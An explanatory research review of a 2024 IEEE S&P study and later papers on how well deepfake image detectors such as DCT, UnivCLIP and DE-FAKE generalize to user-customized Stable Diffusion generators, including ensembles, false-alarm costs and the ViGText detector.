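# Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues (IEEE S&amp;P 2024) on whether deepfake image detectors hold up against newer generators

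## What did the study set out to test, and how?

A deepfake image detector is a program trained to classify images as real or fake. The fakes come from generators, models that learn the patterns in a large collection of images and produce new ones. By 2023 researchers had published many detectors with near-perfect scores, usually on fakes from a few well-known generators. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, asked how much of that performance remains when the generator changes a little, or when someone alters a fake so that detectors label it real.

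Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues tested whether deepfake image detectors hold up against newer generators. After retraining, six of the seven detectors suited to general images scored above 90% on fakes from a generator they had trained on. On fakes from 16 close relatives of that generator, the share that the seven detectors caught fell by an average of between 20% and 54% of its earlier level.

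Sifat Muhammad Abdullah presented the paper in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security. Abdullah was then a doctoral student of Bimal Viswanath at Virginia Tech. The other five authors came from Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at San Antonio.

### Generators that anyone can modify

The study covers two families of image generator. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first network produces images, the second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the second's output is used to improve the first. StyleGAN2, known for lifelike faces, is a GAN.

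A diffusion model creates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* that, during training, an algorithm adds random noise to an image in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can reverse the steps. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this type, works on a compressed version of the image and follows a text prompt.

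The part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP is a foundation model, which means it was pretrained on broad data and other programs can reuse its internal features, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. Some of the detectors below also reuse CLIP's features.

Stable Diffusion is free to download, so users can fine-tune it by continuing its training on images they choose. Full-model fine-tuning updates all the model's parameters and requires expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original model frozen and trains a small number of added parameters in the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. It can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and the resulting file is megabytes in size, compared with gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model. By February 2024, Abdullah and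 colleagues had counted over 3,000 user-customized variants of Stable Diffusion on the sharing sites CivitAI and Hugging Face. Detector developers had mostly tested against a handful of generators.

### Earlier work in the same group

Viswanath's group had already worked on detecting machine-generated content in several media. NoiseScope, a 2020 detector by Jiameng Pu, Viswanath and three co-authors, used an image's noise residual, what remains after software removes the visible content. The 2024 study returns to this idea in its work on improving detectors.

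In the closest precedent, *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) collected 1,869 face-swap videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili and ran seven published detectors on them. The best reached an F1 score (defined below) of 77%, and they judged that none was ready for real use. They attributed the failure largely to a mismatch between the research datasets and the videos people were posting. The program DeepFaceLab had made 94% of the YouTube videos whose method they could identify, yet none of the research datasets they examined was known to contain its output. Adapting a detector to the new videos helped, but it required samples of those videos first, so defenders would still lag behind attackers.

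A paper on machine-written text, co-written by Abdullah, followed in 2023. In an interview that February for Virginia Tech's *Computer science researchers lead the defense against the dark side of tech*, Viswanath pointed out that anyone can download a pretrained model from Hugging Face and use it immediately. "The assumption is that people will do the right things," he said. He was talking about language models, but the remark also applies to Stable Diffusion. He also expected detectors that use a text's meaning to be harder to fool, since an attacker who wants to spread a particular message cannot easily change that meaning. Attackers have more freedom to alter images, and the 2024 study includes fakes that get past a detector after a change as slight as added lipstick.

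### The eight detectors

Abdullah and colleagues chose detectors that had strong published results and available code, and that covered a range of methods. Several are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters across an image and combine the responses over many layers.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | How it reaches a label |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-F | Traces common to images from CNN-based generators | A standard 50-layer image network, retrained on real and fake images |
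| MesoNet | Patterns of middling scale, between pixel noise and visible meaning | A small CNN with few layers |
| Patch-Forensics | Flaws in small patches of a face | A shortened CNN scores each patch, then averages the scores |
| Gram-Net | Texture statistics across the whole image | A CNN with added texture-measuring blocks |
| DCT | Strength of fine and coarse patterns | Logistic regression, a simple linear method |
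| Resynthesis | Errors left after a second model rebuilds the image | A CNN applied to the error map |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP's features for the image | One trained linear layer |
| DE-FAKE | CLIP's features for the image and for a caption | A two-layer network |

CNN-F is conceptually the simplest. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 720,000 images, half of them from a single GAN, and randomly blurred or compressed many of them during training. The classifier then recognized fakes from ten other generators surprisingly well, which suggested that these generators share systematic flaws. MesoNet, from 2018, is the oldest of the eight. Its developers built it to detect face forgeries in video, but it also works on single images.

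Two of the detectors, Patch-Forensics and Gram-Net, look for more specific flaws. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, reasoned that generators differ in how they get the overall structure of a face wrong but make similar mistakes in local detail, such as hair. Patch-Forensics therefore limits its network to a small region at a time. Gram-Net instead uses texture from the whole image. Liu, Qi and Torr (2020), in *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection in the Wild*, found that GAN faces have weaker texture contrast than photographs, and that the difference in coarse texture survives resizing and compression better than fine detail does. Their network measures texture by multiplying the responses of each pair of filters at every position and adding up the products: G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk, where F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The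 sum captures which patterns tend to occur together, but not where they are in the image.

The DCT detector is named after the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine and records the strength of each. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, showed that a linear model could separate GAN images from real ones with 100% accuracy using these frequency features, 24 percentage points better than with raw pixels. GANs tend to leave a regular grid in the frequency spectrum. Ricker and colleagues found almost no such grid in images from most diffusion models, but latent diffusion, the design Stable Diffusion builds on, was an exception. That may help explain why such a simple method does well in the 2024 study. Ricker and colleagues had used the detector's logistic regression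 only in a side experiment comparing how detectable GAN and diffusion images are, so it was less engineered than the other detectors in the study.

In *Beyond the Spectrum*, He, Yu and colleagues (2021) used only real photographs to train a resynthesis model that restores shrunken images to full size. The model leaves larger and more structured errors when it rebuilds a fake, and a classifier learns to recognize these errors. The researchers wanted to stop relying on frequency flaws, which makers of generators can remove once they know about them.

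UnivCLIP was developed in response to a weakness in CNN-F, a classifier trained on GAN images. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested CNN-F on images from a latent diffusion model. It labeled over 99% of the real images correctly but caught only 3% of the fakes, because it had learned to recognize GAN fakes and classified everything else as real. Ojha and colleagues instead used features from a frozen CLIP model, which had not been trained to tell real images from fake ones. They classified each new image either by comparing it with its nearest neighbors among stored examples or by training a single linear layer on the features. Abdullah and colleagues used the linear layer, which worked better on their images.

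In *DE-FAKE*, Sha, Li and colleagues (2022) observed that a photograph usually contains more than its caption mentions, whereas an image generated from a prompt may contain little beyond that prompt. Their detector combines CLIP's features for the image and its caption, and when no caption exists, a captioning model called BLIP writes one. When trained on Stable Diffusion fakes, the detector reached 91% accuracy on images from another generator, GLIDE, compared with 61% for a CNN that used only the images.

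### Two sets of images

The first dataset covers varied content. Its real images are photographs, illustrations and digital art from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned web images that a model had rated highly for visual quality. Abdullah and colleagues counted as real any image that no generative model had produced, whereas earlier researchers had mostly meant camera photographs. To make the fakes, they prompted a generator with each real image's caption, so a photograph captioned "Dawn at a jetty in Glenorchy, New Zealand" has a generated counterpart of the same scene. Without this pairing, a detector might score well by separating landscapes from portraits, which was one of the flaws they found in earlier evaluations.

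The generator for this set was Realistic Vision 1.4, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with over half a million downloads. Users made the 16 generators in the later tests from the same base model. Those tests therefore used generators closely related to a familiar one, so a drop in the detectors' performance is more troubling than a drop on images from a wholly different system would be.

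The second dataset contains only faces. The real ones come from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 high-resolution portrait photographs, and the fakes are StyleGAN2 images released by that model's developers. The authors call this the StyleCLIP dataset, after a program that edits StyleGAN2 faces from text instructions. They needed it for the experiments with adversarial images, which are fakes altered to deceive detectors.

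Each dataset has 16,000 images for training, 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 for the final test, half real and half fake. The real and fake images are carefully matched in content, but Chai and colleagues had warned that if the two kinds differ in file format, a classifier can learn the format and appear to generalize perfectly. To prevent this, they processed both kinds identically. Abdullah and colleagues describe no such step when they explain how they built their datasets, so compression traces may account for part of the high baseline scores below.

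### Retraining and baseline scores

The authors retrained every detector on each dataset that suited it. The published versions had been trained on different images, so comparing them directly would have mixed the quality of each method with the effect of its training data. Ricker and colleagues had shown how much training data matters. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, a detector trained on several GANs caught 26% of diffusion fakes on average, while the same design trained on diffusion models caught 94% of GAN fakes. Retraining also gives the defender a fair chance, so a failure is stronger evidence of a weakness in the method. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2025 detector on the same two datasets without retraining it. Its accuracy was 82.0% and 80.8%, lower than that of nearly all the older detectors after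 retraining.

The authors started from the developers' trained versions of seven detectors and trained the eighth, DCT, from scratch, using only 3,000 images to save computation. For six of the eight, they had to search for better training settings than the recommended ones.

The study reports recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of fake images that a detector flags as fake. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

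| Detector | Recall (%), Stable Diffusion set | Recall (%), face set | Precision (%), Stable Diffusion set | Precision (%), face set | F1 (%), Stable Diffusion set | F1 (%), face set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-F | 83.80 | 97.10 | 99.41 | 99.90 | 90.94 | 98.48 |
| MesoNet | 98.00 | 99.50 | 99.99 | 96.70 | 98.98 | 98.08 |
| Patch-Forensics | not tested (faces only) | 91.30 | not tested | 91.76 | not tested | 91.53 |
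| Gram-Net | 99.10 | 99.60 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.55 | 99.80 |
| DCT | 88.80 | 99.60 | 100 | 100 | 94.07 | 99.80 |
| Resynthesis | 86.50 | 98.70 | 85.39 | 98.80 | 85.94 | 98.75 |
| UnivCLIP | 93.90 | 92.20 | 90.20 | 93.79 | 92.01 | 92.99 |
| DE-FAKE | 94.20 | 78.80 | 93.82 | 74.41 | 94.01 | 76.54 |

The authors suspect that DE-FAKE does poorly on faces because the captions it uses for real and generated portraits differ too little to help. The entries of 99.99% presumably stand for 100%, since the test included 1,000 real images and a single false alarm would lower the figure by about a tenth of a point.

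Precision also depends on how common fakes are. UnivCLIP's precision of 90.20% corresponds to about 102 false alarms among the 1,000 real images in the test. On a website where one image in a hundred is fake, the same error rates would produce roughly 1,010 false alarms for every 94 fakes caught, and precision would fall below 9%.

For the main comparisons, the authors use recall loss (ΔR), the drop in a detector's recall from the original test set to a new set of fakes, as a percentage of its original recall. DCT caught 88.80% of the fakes in the Stable Diffusion test set and an average of 71.32% of those from the 16 user-customized generators, so its recall loss is (88.80 − 71.32) / 88.80, or about 19.7%. The share of fakes it missed rose from 11% to 29%. Because ΔR is relative to each detector's original recall, a detector with a small loss can still have low recall on the new fakes. ΔR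 also doesn't measure false alarms, because its calculation involves no real images.

### What the study leaves out

The study covers still images generated entirely by a model, not video, face swaps or other partial edits of real photographs. Abdullah and colleagues left out closed commercial generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E because their experiments required a model they could download and, for the adversarial images, retrain. They also rejected two open systems, CogView and VQGAN-CLIP, for poor image quality, reasoning that a person could spot those fakes without a detector.

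## Why do detectors miss images from user-customized generators?

All eight detectors had done well in their developers' own tests. Before running new tests, Abdullah and colleagues reviewed the earlier ones and concluded that some of the high scores came from how researchers had chosen their test images.

### Why earlier scores looked better

Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues made three criticisms, one of which was that developers had not always matched the content and visual quality of their real and fake images. Mismatched subjects can mislead a classifier. Poor-looking fakes can too, because the classifier may learn crude flaws that a better generator does not produce.

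Developers had also done little adversarial testing, in which someone deliberately tries to get fakes past the detector. For four detectors, they had only checked whether the detector still worked after basic image processing such as blurring or compression. Abdullah and colleagues found no adversarial evaluation for DCT and UnivCLIP. The Patch-Forensics team studied a deliberate attacker but assumed the attacker had full access to the detector's internals, which is often unrealistic. DE-FAKE's developers tested attackers with and without such access, and their detector's performance fell significantly.

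The remaining criticism was that test images had shown only a few kinds of subject, such as faces, animals, bedrooms and buildings. Text-to-image generators can fake almost anything, so a detector that scores well on bedrooms may still miss a faked news photograph.

### The case against UnivCLIP

The main example was UnivCLIP, the newest of the eight detectors, whose developers had made strong claims about generalization, a detector's ability to recognize fakes from generators it was not trained on. Abdullah and colleagues objected that the developers had not discussed matching the content of their training images, and that their fakes looked worse than their real images.

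To support the point about quality, Abdullah and colleagues used the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares two sets of images through the features that an image-recognition network computes. A value near zero means the sets are very similar. The distance between real and fake images was 0.023 and 0.017 for two generators in UnivCLIP's original test, and 0.008 for the new Stable Diffusion set. This is a two- to threefold difference, although they call it an order of magnitude.

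They also plotted CLIP's features for both collections in two dimensions. The real and fake images from UnivCLIP's original data formed almost separate clusters, while those from the new datasets overlapped. In his slides for a talk, *Investigating Foundation Models Through the Lens of Security*, Viswanath reports 94% accuracy on the original data and 49% on the new Stable Diffusion set. Since half the images in the new set are fake, 49% is no better than guessing.

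These figures appear right after a slide on UnivCLIP's nearest-neighbor method and probably describe it, but Viswanath does not label them. The original paper by Ojha and colleagues reports 94.19% for the other version of UnivCLIP, a trained linear layer, on images from a latent diffusion model, and about 90% to 91% for the nearest-neighbor version on the same images. The figures may therefore come from two different classifiers, in which case some of the drop is due to the change of classifier.

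Abdullah and colleagues concluded that their plots invalidate UnivCLIP's fundamental claim, that CLIP's features and a nearest-neighbor search are enough for good generalization. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because a linear layer they trained on the same features reached an F1 score of 92% on the Stable Diffusion set. The features therefore contain information that separates real images from fakes. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and its features mostly describe what a picture shows. When every photograph has a generated counterpart of the same scene, the nearest stored example is likely to have a similar subject, whether it is real or fake. A linear layer can give more weight to the few features that differ between real and fake images.

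The complaint about content is also weaker than it looks. Ojha and colleagues did use the captions of their real images as prompts for their text-to-image fakes, as Abdullah and colleagues did later. They also tested UnivCLIP against image processing that an attacker might apply. Abdullah and colleagues credited other detectors with this kind of test, but not UnivCLIP. Matching content may also matter less than the criticism implies. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) trained detectors on real images that did or did not correspond to the fakes, and found only marginal differences in performance. They had far more training data than Abdullah and colleagues, which may be why the mismatch did so little harm.

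File format and image size are a more convincing explanation. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, list UnivCLIP's data among several collections in which the real images are JPEG files and the fakes are lossless PNG files. UnivCLIP's real images also vary in size, while its fakes all measure 256 × 256 pixels. To test whether a detector would rely on the difference in format, Grommelt and colleagues took one trained on another collection with the same mismatch and gave it real portraits stored as PNG files. It labeled 80% of them correctly, rising to 95% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Only the compression had changed, so the detector was partly recognizing JPEG files.

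Whatever the cause, UnivCLIP's original scores overstated its performance on newer images. Park and Owens measured 82% accuracy for the published version on its developers' own test set, and between 53% and 64% on more recent collections. Two of UnivCLIP's three developers later worked on *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which the published version caught only 18% of a set of Stable Diffusion fakes.

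Results in the original paper had already shown that the detector's accuracy could drop even when the generator's parameters stayed the same. When Ojha and colleagues turned on guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely, the linear version's accuracy on the latent diffusion model fell from 94% to 74%.

### Sixteen versions of one generator

For the main experiment, Abdullah and colleagues selected 16 generators that internet users had made from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Eight are LoRAs for narrow purposes such as increasing sharpness, adjusting brightness, reducing noise or changing skin texture. The other eight, with names such as DreamShaper and epiCRealism, are fully fine-tuned models, mostly meant for photorealism or a polished artistic style. The researchers avoided generators that would change the pictures' subject, because they thought it unfair to expect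 a detector to handle entirely different content.

A LoRA changes a layer's weights from W to W + αΔW, where ΔW is the product of two small trained matrices and α sets the strength of the change. Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues used α = 0.5 to keep the content mostly intact. At full strength, the images would probably differ more from the detectors' training data, so the experiment may understate the effect of these LoRAs.

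Each generator produced 1,000 images from the same captions as the fakes in the original Stable Diffusion test set, so a fall in recall reflects the change of generator rather than a difference in what the images depict.

By two measures, the fakes from customized generators were about as good as the original fakes, so a person would have no easier time spotting them. CLIP-Score, which measures how closely an image matches its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.81 for both the LoRAs and the fully fine-tuned models, compared with 0.82 for the original fakes. The KID between real and fake images was 0.006 for the LoRAs and 0.008 for the fully fine-tuned models, compared with 0.008 originally.

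The study tested seven detectors, leaving out Patch-Forensics because it works only on faces. All seven lost recall. The average loss (ΔR) across the 16 generators was smallest for DCT, at 19.69%, and largest for CNN-F, MesoNet and Gram-Net, at 38.26% to 53.92%. These three detectors all classify images with CNNs. MesoNet and Gram-Net also had the two highest F1 scores on the original test set, at about 99%, so a near-perfect score on familiar fakes was a poor predictor of performance on slightly different ones.

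The two detectors that use CLIP's features did particularly badly on LoRA images. UnivCLIP lost an average of 42.66% of its recall on these images and DE-FAKE lost 51.35%, so DE-FAKE caught fewer than half of the fakes. The losses varied widely between LoRAs. According to Viswanath's slides, UnivCLIP lost 64.5% of its recall on the hardest LoRA, and other detectors lost up to 90%, except for DCT, which lost at most 23.5%.

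On the fully fine-tuned models, UnivCLIP did much better. Abdullah and colleagues give only its highest loss on these, 28.87%, but its average recall can be worked out from their other figures:

| Detector | Recall (%), original test set | Recall (%), 8 LoRAs | Recall (%), 8 fully fine-tuned models | Recall (%), all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 88.8 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| UnivCLIP | 93.9 | 53.8 | 83.3 | 68.6 |

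Abdullah and colleagues conclude that frequency features generalize best, which is true on average and for the LoRAs. On fully fine-tuned models, however, UnivCLIP caught more of the fakes than DCT and lost less recall (about 11%, compared with 20%). The two detectors' different weaknesses help explain why the team later tried combining them.

Surprisingly, UnivCLIP did worse on LoRAs, which add only a small number of parameters, than on fully fine-tuned models. The choice of training data may be part of the reason. The detectors were trained on images from Realistic Vision, a fully fine-tuned model designed for realism, and most of the eight fully fine-tuned models tested have similar aims, whereas the LoRAs directly change sharpness, contrast or noise. But similarity to the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the best detector tested by Shahjahan and colleagues was also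 weaker on the LoRAs. That detector scored between 69% and 89% accuracy on the same 16 generators without retraining.

### Why frequency features held up

To find out why DCT lost the least, Abdullah and colleagues averaged its frequency features over 1,000 images of each kind. The fakes in the training set had distinctive traces in their frequency spectrum. Images from the LoRAs and the fully fine-tuned models had similar traces, but real images did not. A detector that relies on these traces can therefore recognize many images from a customized generator it was not trained on.

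The traces probably survive because of Stable Diffusion's last step, in which a separate network, the decoder, converts every image from a compressed version into pixels. A LoRA of the kind used here changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, so the decoder stays the same. Full-model fine-tuning could alter the decoder, but the averaged spectra suggest that any changes were too small to remove the traces.

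Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested the importance of the decoder directly. They took a set R of real images, compressed each one with the encoder E of a latent diffusion model, and restored it with the decoder D. The resulting set of fakes was

F = {D(E(x)) : x ∈ R}.

Each fake is a near-identical copy of a photograph, with the same subject, size and shape, made without a prompt or denoising. They then trained a standard 50-layer CNN to tell the copies from the originals. It caught over 99% of fakes from several versions of Stable Diffusion, and all of those from a faster model derived from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. When they randomly compressed, blurred and resized the test images, it still caught over 86% of the Stable Diffusion fakes.

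This result casts doubt on the 2024 study's conclusion that CNN-based detectors cannot learn features that generalize. CNN-F uses the same type of 50-layer network, and the difference lies largely in the training images. In the 2024 study, real and fake images shared a caption but could differ in color, texture, sharpness and composition, and a network can use any of these differences to reduce its training errors. Customization changes them, so a detector that depends on them begins to fail. In the set made by Sundara Rajan and colleagues, the decoder's traces were almost the only difference between real and fake images. Resynthesis also uses a CNN, but applies it to error maps. Its average loss in the 2024 study was smaller than that of the three CNN detectors above, which also suggests that the input matters more than the type of network.

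Customized models can also differ in ways their users never intended. Park and Owens point out that small processing details, such as how someone resized or compressed the training images, can strongly affect whether a detector recognizes a generator's output. They compared detectors trained on 1,000 diffusion models with detectors trained on 10 popular ones, using the same number of images. Training on the larger group always gave better results, even though many of its models were variants of Stable Diffusion. This suggests that the variants don't all leave the same traces.

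Some of DCT's lead may come from image size. The fakes in the Stable Diffusion set all measure 512 × 512 pixels, while the width and height of the real images vary by up to 150 pixels around 500. Grommelt and colleagues warn that detectors based on the discrete cosine transform can pick up such differences, because size affects the frequency spectrum. Abdullah and colleagues also computed the features from the whole image, whereas the detector's developers had used a small square at its center. If all the customized generators produced images of the same size as the training fakes, a detector that had partly learned size would appear to generalize well. Abdullah and colleagues did not test this.

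The other reason is an inconsistency in the paper. DCT had 100% precision on the original test set, so it raised no false alarms. On the 16 customized generators, its reported average precision was 84.74%. If each test included 1,000 real images, as the original one did, that corresponds to nearly 130 false alarms. False alarms come only from real images, so changing only the fakes cannot create them. Either the real images or the detector must have changed between the two measurements, and it is unclear from the paper which. If the detector changed, the 19.69% recall loss compares two different versions of it and is less reliable than it appears.

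### Close relatives and distant ones

All 16 generators share a base model with the source of the training fakes, so the experiment shows only how well detectors work on generators closely related to the one they were trained on. DCT's good result may not carry over to a generator with a different architecture, which might leave different traces.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues found that performance can fall sharply in that situation. They took three detectors trained on latent diffusion images, including two versions of their own, and tested them on images from FLUX.1-dev, an open model that compresses images into 16 channels, while most versions of Stable Diffusion use four. The detectors caught between 3% and 26% of the FLUX images, after catching at least 99% of the Stable Diffusion fakes.

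The 16 generators are also a small and unusual sample of what people share. Abdullah and colleagues counted over 3,000 variants of Stable Diffusion on two sites. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found 231,252 models on CivitAI alone in January 2025. Of these, 9,948 were complete generators and 221,304 were add-ons, such as LoRAs, that need a complete generator to work. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the later one includes models made from other bases. But in *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) cite a count of more than 100,000 Stable Diffusion variants on CivitAI, so the earlier figure is far out of date even counting only those variants.

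Most of these models do something quite different from the ones in the experiment. Wagner and Cetinic found that creators had tagged about half of them "character" and about a third "anime". Few people would mistake an anime drawing for a photograph, but the roughly 15% of add-ons that imitate particular people are a more obvious concern. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable models of this kind, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. A person can make one with as few as 20 pictures of the subject and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The 2024 study includes none of these because Abdullah and colleagues chose only generators that preserve the original content. They also left out pictures made with several LoRAs at once, which they suggest studying in later research.

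Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still a sensible choice of base, because it was the most common starting point for LoRAs on CivitAI, according to *What Lurks Within?* (2025). Users have since also adopted other bases. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) surveyed 63,288 LoRAs on a large sharing site, including some for FLUX and the newer Qwen-Image and Z-Image. A detector trained only on relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may miss images from these models for the same reason the earlier detectors missed FLUX.

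## Can detectors be made to generalize better?

Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues tried two ways to catch more fakes from user-customized generators. Both start from DCT, the detector whose recall had dropped the least.

### Frequency features of the noise

To make DCT depend less on what a picture shows, Abdullah and colleagues added content-agnostic features, which come from an image's noise residual.

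Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues ran each image through a denoising network called MM-BSN and kept the noise it separated from the visible content. The DCT detector already used frequency features of the whole image. They computed the same features for the noise and retrained the detector on both sets combined.

The new version lost less recall on 12 of the 16 customized generators. On the fully fine-tuned models, the average loss (ΔR) fell from 19.68% to 14.29%. On the LoRAs, it fell only from 19.69% to 19.21%. If recall on the original test set stayed at 88.8%, the detector now caught about 76% of the fakes from fully fine-tuned models, up from 71%. Abdullah and colleagues don't report the new version's recall on that test set or its precision, so some of the gain could come from flagging more images overall, including real ones.

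Abdullah, Viswanath and colleagues do not explain why the LoRAs benefited so little. One plausible reason is that several of these LoRAs sharpen the image, add detail or reduce noise, which alters the residual that the new features describe. DCT may also have had too few training images. It learned from only 3,000, while a 512 × 512 image has 262,144 frequency values per color channel and the residual adds as many again.

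Abdullah and colleagues expected better noise extraction and better learning methods to help, and other groups have since worked on both. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) reports that a newer residual-based detector averaged 85.9% accuracy over four datasets, ahead of ten competitors. Shahjahan and colleagues added MM-BSN residuals to a 2025 detector and made several other changes, but they did not measure what the residuals contributed. They estimated that this would take another six to eight weeks on a high-end graphics processor.

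### Pairing two detectors

The second repair is to combine detectors into an ensemble. Abdullah and colleagues paired DCT with one other detector and flagged an image as fake if either of them did. They also paired UnivCLIP with other detectors. The table gives averages over the 16 customized generators.

| Detector or pair | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Estimated false alarms per 1,000 real images |
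|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT alone | 84.74 | 71.32 | 77.27 | 128 |
| DCT + UnivCLIP | 82.97 | 89.95 | 86.25 | 185 |
| DCT + Gram-Net | 86.63 | 86.01 | 86.21 | 133 |
| DCT + DE-FAKE | 83.26 | 89.46 | 86.16 | 180 |
| DCT + MesoNet | 83.70 | 85.63 | 84.57 | 167 |
| DCT + Resynthesis | 78.00 | 87.13 | 82.26 | 246 |
| DCT + CNN-F | 85.64 | 77.64 | 81.29 | 130 |
| UnivCLIP alone | 90.09 | 68.56 | 76.80 | 75 |
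| UnivCLIP + Gram-Net | 90.90 | 81.84 | 85.26 | 82 |

The last column is a rough estimate, not a figure from the study. It assumes that each test had 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images. With precision P and recall R written as fractions, the number of false alarms is 1,000 × R × (1 − P) / P.

DCT and UnivCLIP work well together because they tend to miss different images. DCT missed about 29% of the fakes and UnivCLIP about 31%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same image about 9% of the time and the pair would catch 91%, which is close to the almost 90% it actually caught.

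From these results, Abdullah and colleagues conclude that combining frequency features with features from a foundation model improves generalization. But pairing DCT with Gram-Net, which relies on texture rather than a foundation model, came within 0.04 points of the best F1 score and raised fewer false alarms. The table better supports the simpler conclusion that it helps to combine detectors that use different evidence. Abdullah and colleagues also argue that a detector based on a pretrained model is easier to build, which is a practical advantage whatever the scores.

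However, Gram-Net may be a poor choice for less familiar generators. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) compared detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a GAN. Gram-Net and other traditional CNN detectors were nearly perfect on the GAN used in their training, but their accuracy often fell below 55% on generators outside their training data. Detectors based on CLIP or frequency features generalized better.

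In his slides, Viswanath reports a more striking result for the eight LoRAs, where adding DCT features to UnivCLIP cut the average recall loss from 42% to 8%. But DCT alone lost 19.6% on these LoRAs, so the gain over the better single detector is much smaller. Viswanath does not report precision or say how he combined the features. He may have trained one classifier on both sets or let two classifiers vote as in the paper.

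### The cost in false alarms

If an image is flagged whenever either of two detectors flags it, the pair will raise at least as many false alarms as either detector alone. DCT and UnivCLIP together would wrongly flag an estimated 185 of every 1,000 real images. If a website received 10,000 images, 100 of them fake, the pair would catch about 90 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 1,830 real images, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

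A stricter rule would flag an image only when both detectors do. Abdullah and colleagues did not report this option, but based on their averages, it would catch about half of the fakes and wrongly flag roughly 20 of every 1,000 real images. On the same website, about one in five flagged images would be fake.

These estimates depend on DCT's precision, for which the study gives two conflicting figures. A later test suggests that one of them, 100% on the original test set, is a mistake. In *ViGText*, ALBarqawi, Nazzal and colleagues (2026) ran DCT on the same test set while evaluating their own detector. They obtained the same recall, 88.80%, but a precision of 83.30%, which means about 178 false alarms among 1,000 real images. That precision would lower DCT's F1 score on the original test from the published 94% to 86%. The discrepancy is not fully resolved, because the study's other figure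 implies 128 false alarms.

DCT's false-alarm rate weakens the finding that frequency features generalize best. A detector that readily labels images fake will catch more fakes from any generator, and ΔR doesn't count false alarms. DCT caught 71% of the customized fakes but flagged between 13% and 18% of real images, while UnivCLIP caught 69% and flagged about 8%. If both detectors were set to the same false-alarm rate, UnivCLIP might catch more of the fakes.

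DCT also depended heavily on image size. When ALBarqawi and colleagues changed the test images from 512 × 512 pixels to 450 × 450, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 46.6%. At 550 × 550 it was 51.6%. The detector caught only about 6% of the fakes at both of the new sizes. (The published table lists this figure as precision, but it is consistent with the accuracy only if it is recall.) UnivCLIP stayed above 92% accuracy at both sizes. The test does not establish whether DCT had learned the size itself or resizing had blurred the frequency traces it relies on. Either way, DCT would add little to an ensemble on a website that resizes uploads.

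### ViGText: adding written explanations

ALBarqawi and colleagues designed ViGText partly in response to the 2024 study, and presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It combines image features with text from a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. The detector works in four steps:

1. It divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches. A pretrained image network computes features for each patch and for the patch's frequency pattern, and the program averages the two.
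2. A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, receives the image with labeled grid lines drawn over it. The prompt asks the model to decide whether the image is real and to explain why, naming the patches concerned.
3. The program turns the explanations into a graph, a network of linked points. Each word is a point, with links for grammatical relationships. Further links connect the words to the patches they describe and neighboring patches to each other.
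4. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, classifies the whole graph as real or fake.

In one example, the vision-language model pointed to unevenly spaced window blinds in two patches of a kitchen. Its explanations are often wrong, and ALBarqawi and colleagues accept that such models cannot reliably identify fakes on their own. The graph network is supposed to learn when an explanation does not fit the patches.

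ALBarqawi and colleagues trained ViGText on the Stable Diffusion set from the 2024 study and report that the average F1 score on customized generators rose from 72.45% to 98.32%. The 98.32% is the mean of three groups: 97.18% for the eight original LoRAs, 98.49% for the eight fully fine-tuned models, and 99.28% for eight new LoRAs based on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The mean for the original 16 generators alone is about 97.8%. They compared ViGText with DCT, DE-FAKE and UnivCLIP separately, but not with the ensemble of DCT and UnivCLIP, which had already reached 86.25% on those 16. ViGText improves on the ensemble by about 12 points, which is still a large gain.

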